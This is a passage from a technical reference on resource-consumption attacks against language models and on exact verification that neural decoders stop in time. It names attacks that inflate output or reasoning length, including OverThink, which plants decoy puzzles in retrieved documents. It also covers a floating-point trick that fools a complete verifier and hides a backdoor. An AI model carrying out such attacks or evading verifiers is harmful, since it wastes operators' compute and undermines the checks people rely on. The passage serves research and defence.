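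Delaying the end token gets harder as the output grows. Gu and colleagues describe a newer attack, LoopLLM, that instead pushes the model into repeating itself, the behaviour that Wang and colleagues had noticed in their translator. In Gu and colleagues' tests, LoopLLM filled more than 90% of the permitted length, while the end-token attacks it was compared with reached only about 20%, so a model that looks fairly resistant to one kind of attack can still be highly vulnerable to another.

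### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. It can stop reasoning at the wrong point even without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. All the attacks below concern transformers, and most of the results are token counts over sampled runs, not the single length ℓ(x′) of greedy decoding.

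Gradient attacks also work on reasoning models. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) optimised inputs on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using an objective that partly rewarded delaying the final answer. The same inputs also increased computation in DeepSeek-R1 itself, in QwQ and in OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, whose weights the attackers could not see. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used no gradients. They altered the logic of mathematics problems, for example by removing a premise or making one contradict another, and recorded outputs up to 26.1 times as long on the MATH benchmark. Prompts evolved on a small model also worked on large commercial ones. However, removing a premise changes the problem, so some extra reasoning is justified.

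*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the user's question unchanged and plants an unrelated puzzle in a web page or document that the model consults. Reasoning increased up to 13-fold on one set of factual questions and up to 46-fold on another, while the answers stayed correct. In one example, a question about the first human landing on Mars took 384 reasoning tokens with the clean document and 10,624 with the altered one. The inserted text is substantial, so it would fall far outside a small radius δ. Irrelevant details added to pictures had a weaker effect, increasing reasoning at most 2.7-fold.

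The models did not reason longest on the problems people would find hardest. Averaged over three models, a simple Sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when they can check each small step and backtrack, which they can't do as well on very hard problems. If so, a developer can't find the inputs that cause the longest runs just by testing the hardest questions.

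Kumar and colleagues also compared four attacks on OpenAI's o1, using the same kind of factual question. Without an attack, o1 used about 920 reasoning tokens on average. Under three of the attacks it used about 590, 1,100 and 1,610, so it would have looked robust if those had been the only ones tested. One of the three, ReasoningBomb, had produced 6 to 7 times the normal number of tokens in its own authors' tests, according to Gu and colleagues. The fourth attack, OverThink, raised o1's average to about 13,500. Kumar and colleagues created OverThink, and the setting may have favoured it, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

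## How does mixed-integer programming decide termination exactly?

When an attack fails, either no counterexample exists or the search missed one. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues encoded every condition that a counterexample must satisfy as a mixed-integer program (MIP), which a general-purpose solver can search exhaustively. A MIP is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Earlier researchers had encoded feed-forward networks, which have no loop, in the same way, and Wang and colleagues added the feedback loop.

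### The network as linear constraints

A linear constraint fixes or limits a weighted sum of variables. The perturbation set for an image can be written as linear constraints because it only limits each pixel to a range. Wang and colleagues encoded only images, but a perturbed sentence could be encoded this way too. Each position would have a 0-or-1 variable for every vocabulary word, with exactly one of them equal to 1, and another constraint would limit how many positions may change. With the German-English translator's vocabulary, a ten-token sentence would need about 365,000 such variables.

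The weights of a trained network are also constants, so a fully connected or convolutional layer becomes a set of linear equations between its inputs and outputs. The sum W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b inside a recurrent step becomes linear equations in the same way.

The ReLU needs more work because its graph has a bend. Call the unit's input p and its output y, so that y = max(0, p), and suppose that p lies between L and U for every permitted input. Wang and colleagues compute L and U by interval arithmetic. They then add one binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

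y ≥ 0

y ≥ p

y ≤ U·a

y ≤ p − L(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 gives the flat piece of the ReLU. The third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires p ≤ 0, and the fourth has no effect because p − L is never negative. Setting a = 1 gives the sloping piece. The fourth constraint becomes y ≤ p, which together with the second forces y = p. The first then requires p ≥ 0, and the third has no effect because y is already at most U.

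This is the big-M method, named after the large constant M that traditionally switches off a constraint when it should not apply. Here, U and −L serve as M. They must be valid bounds. If U is too small, the constraints exclude runs that the controller can make, and the solver may then report a false property as proved. If U is larger than necessary, the encoding remains exact but the problem is harder to solve.

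Many units don't need a binary variable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls a unit stably active if L ≥ 0, so y = p, and stably inactive if U ≤ 0, so y = 0. Only an unstable ReLU, whose input can have either sign within the computed bounds, needs the four constraints and the binary variable.

### The chosen token and its feedback

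Wang and colleagues encode the choice of the highest-scoring token with one binary per token. Let M_t stand for the highest score at step t, let L_z be a lower bound on the score of token z, and let U_max be the largest of the upper bounds on the scores. The constraints are

M_t ≥ o_t[z] for every token z

M_t ≤ o_t[z] + (U_max − L_z)(1 − b_t[z]) for every token z

the sum of all b_t[z] = 1

The last line makes exactly one binary variable equal to 1. For the token with that variable, the second line becomes M_t ≤ o_t[z], so its score must be the highest. For every other token, the right-hand side is at least U_max, so the second line doesn't limit M_t.

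Suppose the scores of "6", "1" and end are 2, 3 and 1. The first line requires M_t to be at least 3. Setting the binary of "6" to 1 would require M_t to be at most 2, and setting the binary of end to 1 would require M_t to be at most 1, so both binaries must be 0. The only solution has the binary of "1" equal to 1 and M_t = 3.

Bounds on the scores can rule out some tokens before the mixed-integer program is solved. If one token's score is always below 1 and another's is always above 2, the first can never have the highest score. Tjeng and colleagues use this shortcut for a classifier's labels, and it applies equally to a decoder's tokens.

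The feedback is now a single linear expression:

x_(t+1) = the sum over all tokens z of b_t[z] · emb[z]

where emb[z] is the embedding of token z. Because one binary is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is the embedding of the winner. A discontinuous operation has become a sum of constants multiplied by binaries.

When two tokens tie for the highest score, the constraints allow either token's binary variable to be 1. The program therefore covers both branches, and a proof holds for every tie-breaking rule. A counterexample may use a branch that the real software never takes, but running the controller on that input will reveal this.

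Unrolling completes the encoding by repeating the constraints for one recurrent step K times, with the same weights but new variables and bounds in each copy. The digit captioner's decoder has 32 hidden units, so each copy adds at most 32 binary variables for the ReLUs, plus one per token to encode which token is chosen. The image network runs only once, so its constraints appear only once.

### What the maximum means

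The solver has to maximise the smallest of the continue margins m_1, …, m_K. A minimum is not linear, but it takes only one more variable, r:

maximise r, subject to r ≤ m_t for t = 1, …, K

At the maximum, r equals the smallest margin, since nothing else bounds it from above. The highest non-stop score inside each m_t needs its own binary variables, because the controller continues if *any* non-stop token beats the stop token, and the solver has to determine which one does.

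As before, a positive maximum means that a counterexample exists, and the solution contains its pixel values. A maximum of zero or less proves the property. Zero is enough because the stop output wins ties.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes verification in general as finding the sign of an optimum, though its signs are the reverse of those here because it minimises rather than maximises. The solver can therefore stop at the first input with a positive smallest margin, or once it has shown that no such input exists. Finding the exact maximum takes longer but gives more information. A maximum of −0.1, for instance, means that on every permitted input the stop token leads by at least 0.1 at one of the first K steps.

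### Branch and bound

Without its binaries, the problem would be a linear program, which solvers handle well even with many variables. Branch and bound therefore begins by letting each binary take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting linear program is called a relaxation because it permits every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones.

A fractional binary puts a ReLU somewhere between its two pieces. Combining the third and fourth constraints of the big-M encoding and eliminating a leaves

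y ≤ U(p − L)/(U − L)

which is the straight line from the point (L, 0) to the point (U, U). With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between L and U, so no tighter linear relaxation of a single unit exists if the bounds are all that the solver knows about p. Fractional token binaries are stranger: with two of them at one half, the next input is the average of two embeddings, which corresponds to no word.

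Every real run satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed maximum is never below the true one. If it is zero or negative, the solver has proved the property. If it is positive and all the binaries are 0 or 1, the solver has found a real counterexample. If it is positive but some binary is fractional, the solution may not correspond to a real run, so the solver branches. It picks a fractional binary and creates two subproblems, one with that binary fixed at 0 and the other at 1, then solves the relaxation of each. The solver discards a subproblem if its relaxed maximum is not positive or its constraints contradict each other, and branches again otherwise.

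The search must end, because a problem with n binary variables has at most 2^n complete assignments, and each leaves an ordinary linear program. The method is therefore complete as well as sound. But with 100 binary variables there can be about 10^30 assignments, so in practice the method depends on discarding large groups of them early.

A good solver also looks for real counterexamples. The relaxed solution includes values for the pixels, and running the network on them gives a true smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the pixels are a real counterexample and the search ends, even though the relaxed solution was an impossible run. SCIP, the solver that Wang and colleagues used, combines such heuristics with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove some of the impossible solutions without removing any real ones.

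### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own. It has a controller with two hidden units, u and v, which start at zero and follow

u_t = ReLU(2u_(t−1) − 2v_(t−1) + s_t − 1.5)

v_t = ReLU(s_t − 2.5)

The first input is s_1 = 1.5 + x, where x ranges from 1 − δ to 1 + δ, and all later inputs are 0. The score for "go" is u_t and the score for "stop" is 0.6, so the controller continues while u_t exceeds 0.6. The step limit is K = 2.

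Substituting the inputs gives

u_1 = ReLU(x)

v_1 = ReLU(x − 1)

u_2 = ReLU(2u_1 − 2v_1 − 1.5)

At x = 1, the values are u_1 = 1, v_1 = 0 and u_2 = 0.5, and the controller stops at the second step. A larger x raises u_1 and v_1 by the same amount, so u_1 − v_1 never exceeds 1 and u_2 never exceeds 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The controller therefore stops by step 2 whatever the radius, but the methods differ in the radii for which they can prove this.

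Interval arithmetic puts u_1 in [1 − δ, 1 + δ] and v_1 in [0, δ], for δ up to 1. It ignores the fact that both depend on x, and so it combines the largest u_1 with the smallest v_1. The input of u_2 then ranges over

[0.5 − 4δ, 0.5 + 2δ]

The upper end stays within 0.6 only up to δ = 0.05, so intervals prove nothing beyond that radius.

The same intervals determine which units are unstable. The input of v_1 runs from −δ to δ, so v_1 is unstable for any δ above zero. The range for u_2 includes negative numbers once δ exceeds 0.125, and the range for u_1 does once δ exceeds 1. v_2 is always 0 at the second step because its input is −2.5.

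The linear relaxation does better because it keeps the constraint v_1 ≥ x − 1. Together with v_1 ≥ 0 and u_1 = x, this limits the input of u_2 to 0.5, its true maximum. Up to δ = 0.125, u_2 is stably active and equals its input, so the relaxation proves the property. Above that, the relaxation replaces the second ReLU with a triangle as well. With L = 0.5 − 4δ and U = 0.5 + 2δ, the sloping upper side of the triangle, at an input of 0.5, has the height

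(0.5 + 2δ) · 4δ/(6δ) = (1 + 4δ)/3

This is at most 0.6 as long as δ is at most 0.2.

The relaxation fails at δ = 0.3 because setting the binary of u_2 to two thirds allows u_2 to be 0.733 at x = 1, where its real value is 0.5. The solver therefore branches on this binary. If it is 0, u_2 = 0 and the second margin is −0.6. If it is 1, u_2 equals its input, which is at most 0.5, and the margin is at most −0.1. Neither case allows a counterexample, so solving three linear programs proves the property for infinitely many inputs. The true maximum of the margin is −0.1, reached at x = 1.

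| Radius δ | Unstable units | Simplest proof that works |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.05 | 1 | intervals |
| above 0.05, up to 0.125 | 1 | linear relaxation |
| above 0.125, up to 0.2 | 2 | linear relaxation |
| above 0.2, up to 1 | 2 | one split, on u_2 |
| above 1, up to 1.1 | 3 | one split, on u_2 |
| above 1.1 | 3 | splits on u_2 and u_1 |

The choice of split matters even here. At δ = 0.5, if the solver split on v_1 first, the case x ≥ 1 would remain unresolved even after recomputing the intervals, and the solver would still have to split on u_2.

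Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. The table assumes that L and U come from intervals. If the solver first runs a linear program to find the largest possible input to u_2, it gets U = 0.5, and the property follows without a split for every δ up to 1. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and run linear programs only for units that the intervals leave unstable.

Changing 2.5 to 2.6 in the formula for v_t is a small change to the controller, but it makes the property false. The new v_1 = ReLU(x − 1.1) compensates only once x exceeds 1.1. For x between 1 and 1.1, u_2 is therefore 2x − 1.5, which exceeds 0.6 when x exceeds 1.05. At x = 1.08, for example, u_1 is 1.08 and u_2 is 0.66, and the controller doesn't stop until the third step. A counterexample exists for every δ above 0.05. At δ = 0.05 exactly, the maximum is zero because x = 1.05 produces a tie, and the controller stops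 on a tie.

Interval arithmetic gives the same upper bound, 0.5 + 2δ, for both controllers. Above δ = 0.05 this bound is inconclusive for both, but an exact method shows that only one of them always stops in time.

### Splitting only when repairs fail

Another family of exact tools grew out of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical reasoning about cases with an arithmetic solver. The obvious SMT encoding describes each ReLU as an either-or statement. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the logical part may then try every combination of cases, and the number of combinations doubles with each added ReLU.

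*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these splits by postponing them. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first does not require the output to equal the ReLU of the input. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy the linear constraints. Then it looks for a ReLU whose two variables are inconsistent, changes one to fit the other, and repairs any linear constraints this breaks. If the values eventually satisfy all the linear constraints and all the ReLUs, they describe a counterexample, and the search may have found it without splitting any ReLU.

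Repairs alone may keep recreating the same mismatch. In the original worked example with δ = 0.5, a counterexample needs u_2 to be above 0.6, so suppose a simplified search starts at x = 1 and u_2 = 0.6, although the input of u_2 is only 0.5. Raising x to 1.05 brings that input to 0.6, but v_1 is still 0 when it should now be 0.05. Correcting v_1 lowers the input of u_2 to 0.5 again, so u_2 has the same mismatch as before, at a slightly larger x.

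Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU unit and splits the unit when the count reaches 5, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. As in a MIP, one case has an input of at most 0 and an output of 0, and the other has an input of at least 0 and an output equal to it. Reluplex uses no binary variables, whereas a MIP solver starts with one for every unstable unit and chooses which to branch on from those with fractional values. On networks with 300 ReLU units, built to advise drones on avoiding collisions, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to determine which case applied to each of the others. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also delays its splits.

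Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound with a looser relaxation. It keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ p but replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit y ≤ U. In the worked example, with the same interval bounds, this relaxation would need a split once δ exceeded 0.125, whereas the triangle needs none up to 0.2.

Two comparisons, neither involving a recurrent network, suggest that whether mixed-integer programming is faster than Reluplex depends on the encoding. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about the collision networks to Reluplex and to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi answered three almost immediately but reached its four-hour limit on the other five, which required case-splitting. Tjeng and colleagues later used mixed-integer programming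 to find the smallest label-changing perturbations of digit images two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, which they attribute to tighter constraints and better bounds.

### Gates that are not piecewise linear

The encoding is exact because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many regions with a linear formula in each, and fixing all the binary variables selects one region. An LSTM has no such regions because its gates use the sigmoid and tanh functions, which curve everywhere, and it multiplies the gates by other variables. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative, do the same. This seriously limits the encoding's use for termination, since it does not apply directly to Show-and-Tell or the German-English translator.

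Branch and bound can also work on networks with sigmoid activations, but splitting doesn't make the relaxation exact. Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, whereas splitting a sigmoid leaves two curved pieces that must each be relaxed between an upper and a lower line. These lines fit more closely on a shorter range, so repeated splitting can bring the relaxation as close to the real network as needed, though never equal to it. In principle, this is enough to prove termination when the stop signal is highest by a clear margin, but the process may never finish if the worst case is an exact tie.

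*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier of this kind, GenBaB. To split the range of a curved function, GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, because 0 has no special status for such functions and the middle of the range is often a poor choice. It finds these points for a grid of possible ranges before verification starts and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM but is needed only once per network. One split can also help in several places, because an LSTM's memory value enters both a product and a tanh.

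Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on three LSTMs that classify images cut into four or seven pieces. They gave it up to 300 seconds per image to verify that the label would not change.

| LSTM | Images not refuted by an attack | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 pieces, 32 hidden units | 98 | 82 | 84 |
| Colour photographs, 4 pieces, 32 hidden units | 100 | 16 | 20 |
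| Colour photographs, 4 pieces, 64 hidden units | 100 | 9 | 14 |

Splitting helped but left most of the photographs undecided. Shi and colleagues had already removed the photographs that a simpler method could verify, so these two rows show performance only on hard cases.

None of these LSTMs feeds its own output token back as its next input. To verify termination, a tool like GenBaB would also have to handle the jump in the input when the fed-back token changes. For a very small vocabulary, it could treat each possible sequence of tokens as a separate case, since the fed-back embeddings are constant within each case. With K = 4, three tokens are fed back before the last step, so a vocabulary of ten digits gives 1,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^12.

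### Rounding errors

Even for a ReLU controller, the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas the deployed controller rounds its calculations and can behave differently when there is a near-tie. The solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds away the rest, so it may give a wrong answer about the mixed-integer program.

Rounding is a more serious problem when the solver reports that no counterexample exists, because people would rely on that verdict and can't check it by running the controller. If the solver reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the controller on it and counting the steps.

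Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited the solver's rounding in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, because 10^20 + 2020 is rounded to 10^20, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives the correct answer. Their network contains a unit that adds 1 to two huge numbers that cancel. When they run the network, it adds the 1 last and gets the correct sum. The solver reorders the sum and loses the 1, so it misses every input that would change the label. They tested MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with 500 values of one parameter and 17 of another. With each of three underlying solvers, it wrongly reported in every case that no counterexample existed.

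The huge weights are easy to notice, but Zombori and colleagues hid them by spreading the multiplication over 20 or 50 layers, and the verifier still failed in nearly every case. They also used the trick to build a backdoor into a digit classifier, triggered by the brightness of the top left pixel. A similar unit could presumably raise a controller's "go" score when triggered, so that the solver would certify a step limit that an attacker could make the controller exceed. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this particular attack.

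Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier can be wrong even about a network that wasn't built to deceive it. They took two ordinary image classifiers, trained to resist perturbations, and chose only the inputs. They dimmed an image that MIPVerify had verified as robust until it was close to failing verification. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image closest to getting another label, and made random changes of about 2 × 10^−7 to its pixels to try to flip its label. They tried this on 32 images for each classifier, with five standard ways of computing the same network on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a label change that the verifier had ruled out.

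Jia and Rinard looked for borderline images on purpose, so that figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. But the step limit in a termination property can also be borderline, and an attacker could look for the same kind of image. CROWN, an approximate verifier, was less precise but safer here. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove a property that only just held.

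Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly stronger property than necessary, for example proving it at δ = 0.1 and relying on it only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the error stays below the difference. For the same reason, the margin η suggested earlier for near-ties needs a proven limit on the rounding errors of both the solver and the controller, for the order of operations that the machine uses.

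An exact solver makes no rounding errors of its own. Katz and colleagues decided against exact arithmetic for Reluplex because it is usually at least ten times slower, and acknowledged that their checks on accumulated error do not guarantee soundness. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs in exact fractions, with no tolerances. It still uses fast floating-point operations where it can, but rounds each result in the direction that keeps a bound valid. Wang and colleagues used version 6.0, which lacked this mode.

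The new SCIP can also write a certificate, a file that records each split and the reason for discarding each case. A separate, much simpler program can check this file, and a formally verified checker exists. The certificate provides the missing check on a verdict that no counterexample exists, though it does not cover the simplifications SCIP makes before the main search. The slowdown is similar to what Katz and colleagues feared. On a standard collection of general optimisation problems, the exact mode finished 161 of 350 runs within two hours, against 342 for the ordinary mode, and was about ten times slower. Hojny and colleagues did not report results on neural networks.

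An exact solver is not enough, as Jia and Rinard had already pointed out. The bounds L and U must also be free of rounding errors, or the program may exclude real runs before the search begins. And the controller must compute exactly what the program describes, which ordinary deep-learning software doesn't do. To solve this last problem, Jia and Rinard suggest quantising the network, which means restricting its weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted multiple removes the error, so the deployed controller makes the same choices as the verified one at every step.

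## Why does exact verification run out of time as the perturbation grows?

Given unlimited time, the mixed-integer program decides termination at any radius, but Wang and colleagues limited their solver to 30 minutes per picture, which was often too little at larger radii.

### The digit-string experiment

The controller was the small captioner that reads one to three handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues made 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures by placing MNIST digits side by side, with random horizontal shifts and no overlaps. The encoder has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with ReLUs in between. After only 300 training steps, the captioner output at most three digits for every training picture.

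For each picture and radius, the solver SCIP tried to prove that no perturbation within that radius makes the output longer than the correct label. The results included proofs at small radii and counterexamples at large ones, but SCIP ran out of time on a large share of pictures, and did so more often as the radius grew. Wang and colleagues published the shares in a chart without numbers, so only this broad pattern is certain.

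The proved share is a lower bound on the share of pictures that satisfy the property, because some undecided pictures may satisfy it too. Pictures with counterexamples violate the property, so the share without counterexamples is an upper bound. If, in a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, the solver proved the property for 40 at some radius and 25 others had counterexamples, the property would hold for at least 40 pictures and at most 75.

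The true share cannot rise as the radius grows. A larger perturbation set contains every smaller one, so a proof at one radius holds at all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius remains a counterexample at all larger ones. Each picture that satisfies the property without perturbation therefore has a critical radius at which the answer changes from true to false, unless the property holds for every possible picture. A timeout means that the solver did not determine whether the tested radius was above or below the critical radius.

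The number of possible cases is very large. With ten digits and an end token, each decoder step needs up to 32 binary variables for the ReLUs and 11 for the tokens. For a picture of three digits, the limit is K = 4 steps, so the decoder alone needs up to 172 of these variables. Finding the best-scoring digit for the continue margin adds up to ten more per step. Exactly one token wins at each step, so the ReLUs and tokens allow at most 2^128 × 11^4 combinations, or about 5 × 10^42.

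The encoder adds more binary variables. Wang and colleagues do not say how many units it has. For comparison, the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified had two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs, and its input images were only a quarter as wide as the encoder's.

These maximum counts are the same at every radius. The radius affects how many binary variables the solver can fix before it starts searching and how quickly it can discard cases during the search.

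### More ReLUs become unstable

Suppose a ReLU in the first layer has input p on the original picture. If every pixel can change by up to δ, the ReLU's input can change by up to δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a ReLU that reads 25 pixels with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, that sum is 2.5. If p = 0.25, the input can become negative once δ exceeds 0.1, so the ReLU is unstable and needs a binary variable.

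Every unit in the first layer has a threshold like this. In later layers the ranges also widen with δ, so a unit that is unstable at one radius stays unstable at all larger ones.

Tjeng and colleagues increased only the perturbation radius for three classifiers, and the number of unstable units rose in all three. The classifiers had been trained to resist perturbations of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to δ = 0.2 for the captioner. In one classifier, the number of unstable units jumped at a radius just above 0.102. Training had apparently kept many units on one side of zero up to the required radius, but barely beyond it.

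Solving time depends much more on the number of unstable units than on the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training. At a radius of 0.1, one had 121 unstable units on average and took 3.5 seconds per picture. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how binary variables affect running time in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. They computed bounds on units in the third layer of a 500-ReLU digit classifier, using binary variables for some earlier ReLUs and a relaxation for the rest. The time rose from 2.6 seconds with no binary variables to 22.5 seconds with 10, 42 seconds with 20 and 70 seconds with 23, though it stayed at about 16 seconds from 3 to 8 variables.

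Over this range, the solving time grew by an average of about 15% per variable. This is far below the worst case, in which the time doubles with each variable, because the solver discards most combinations early. But if growth continued at 15%, every 100 additional variables would multiply the time by about a million.

### The relaxation gets weaker

A larger radius makes the search harder even if no further units become unstable. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −w/2 to w/2. The relaxation replaces the ReLU with a triangle that allows outputs up to w/4 at an input of 0, where the real output is 0. If doubling the radius doubles this range, it also doubles the error. Errors in one layer pass into the next, and the solver has to split more cases before the relaxation can rule them out.

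An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues separates this effect from the size of the perturbation set. For the faster of the two classifiers above, the solver took 0.08 seconds on average to solve the final program and examined about two cases. Tjeng and colleagues then computed the bounds L and U as though every pixel could take any value, and restricted the pictures to a radius of 0.1 only afterwards. The permitted pictures and the correct answers did not change, but the average solving time rose to 56 seconds, about 700 times as long. The solver examined about 650 cases on average and ran out of time on 0.47% of the pictures.

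Loose bounds also weaken the constraints that choose a token. For a token z, the second constraint in the encoding rearranges to

b_t[z] ≤ 1 − (M_t − o_t[z])/(U_max − L_z)

Suppose "1" wins with a score of 3 and "6" has a score of 2. With tight bounds, such as U_max = 3.2 and L_6 = 1.8, the binary variable for "6" can be at most 0.29 in the relaxation. With looser bounds, such as U_max = 8 and L_6 = −3, it can be as high as 0.91, so the relaxed decoder can feed back a mixture that consists mostly of the losing token's embedding.

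The captioner's encoding is loose partly because Wang and colleagues bound each coordinate of the embedding fed back to the decoder by its smallest and largest values over the entire vocabulary. If the first coordinate is −1 for one token and 1 for another, its range includes [−1, 1] even when the decoder can select neither token. Many ReLUs may therefore start out unstable from the second step on, at any radius.

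A wide range does little harm when the perturbation radius is small. Once the scores rule out all tokens but one, the next input is a known vector, and a solver can recompute the ranges that follow. At a larger radius, several tokens remain possible, and the range stays wide until the solver branches on them.

### Interval errors compound from step to step

In a recurrent network, interval errors also carry over from one step to the next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two units, p and q, and no ReLUs:

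p_t = 0.6(p_(t−1) + q_(t−1)) + 0.5x_t

q_t = 0.6(q_(t−1) − p_(t−1)) + 0.5x_t

Both units start at zero, and each input x_t can be anywhere between −ε and ε. Apart from the new input, each step rotates the point (p, q) by 45 degrees and reduces its distance from zero by about 15%. The effect of old inputs therefore fades, and the point always stays within about 4.7ε of zero.

Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit, and the two ranges form an upright square. After the square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is √2 times as wide. Each step therefore multiplies the computed width by about 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2, although the real state is shrinking. After t steps, the computed range of each unit extends to 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) on either side of zero. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

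The table compares the largest value that p can really reach with the largest value that intervals allow, both as multiples of ε.

| Steps | Real maximum of p | Interval maximum of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 12.98 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 93.34 |

Both columns scale with ε, so the ratio between them is the same at every radius. The wrapping effect lowers the radius at which ReLUs count as unstable. Suppose a ReLU receives p + 0.1 at step 20. Its input can actually become negative only if ε exceeds 0.034, but with interval bounds it counts as unstable once ε exceeds 0.0011. The interval threshold halves with roughly every four additional steps.

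The wrapping effect enters the mixed-integer program only through the bounds L and U, because the program's equations connect p and q at every step and so preserve the rotation. The digit captioner also runs for at most four steps in these proofs. In the example, four steps make the range less than twice as wide as it should be, so wrapping may not have been the main obstacle for the captioner, though it could be a serious one for a 20-word caption.

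Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes don't wrap if the weights connecting one state to the next are all nonnegative, because no cancellation is lost. Trained recurrent networks usually don't meet this condition, since they have weights of both signs.

The effect can be worse for gated networks. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM whose real states stay within a range proportional to ε. Its interval range still grows towards a width of at least 0.94 for *every* ε above zero, and an LSTM unit's output can only lie between −1 and 1. Reducing ε only delays this growth, by a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε.

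Other kinds of bounds have shown a similar loss of precision on trained networks. The tool in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* uses bounds that change linearly with time. It could generally prove fewer properties for longer sequences, because these bounds became looser at each step while the units' actual values usually grew little.

### Possible output sequences multiply

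If the radius is too small to change any token, the decoder has only one possible output sequence. At a larger radius, a second token may become possible at some step. The next input can then jump from one embedding to another, and the size of this jump does not depend on δ. The solver may have to analyze the rest of the run separately for each token.

With K = 4, there are 1,000 possible sequences of fed-back digits, but only 8 if two digits are possible at each step, and 27 if three are. A captioner limited to 20 words and an end token has K = 21, so even two possible words at each step give 2^20 paths, about a million. The solver can stop searching a path only once it has proved that the network must output the end token in time.

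Like the controller, a classifier chooses the highest of several scores, but it has no feedback. Tjeng and colleagues verified four digit classifiers with the same architecture, each trained for a different perturbation radius and tested at that radius. Before the search, they used bounds on the scores to rule out labels that could not have the highest score.

| Radius | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out, of 10 | Cases searched | Total time per picture |
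|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 116 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 151 | 4.6 | 31.6 | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 173 | 2.7 | 57.3 | 5.1 s |

All entries are averages. The search became 30 times as large, while the number of unstable units rose by less than half. The total time did not grow in proportion to the search, probably because computing bounds took most of it. At a radius of 0.1, the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds.

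These are four separately trained networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the radius. Training for a larger radius also raised the error on unperturbed pictures, from 1.9% for the first network to 26.1% for the last.

If the number of possible digits at each of a decoder's three steps matched the number of possible labels for these classifiers, the number of paths would rise from about 40 at the smallest radius to about 390 at the largest.

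Another pair of classifiers suggests that the number of labels still possible after bounding can matter as much as the number of unstable units. One has 48,064 ReLUs and the other 500, but at a radius of 0.1 they had almost the same number of unstable units, 312 and 298. Verification took 46 seconds per picture for the larger network and 312 seconds for the smaller one. The bounds ruled out an average of 6.9 labels in the larger network and none in the smaller one. The networks differ in other ways too, so the labels cannot be the whole explanation.

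### What NP-hardness says about the radius

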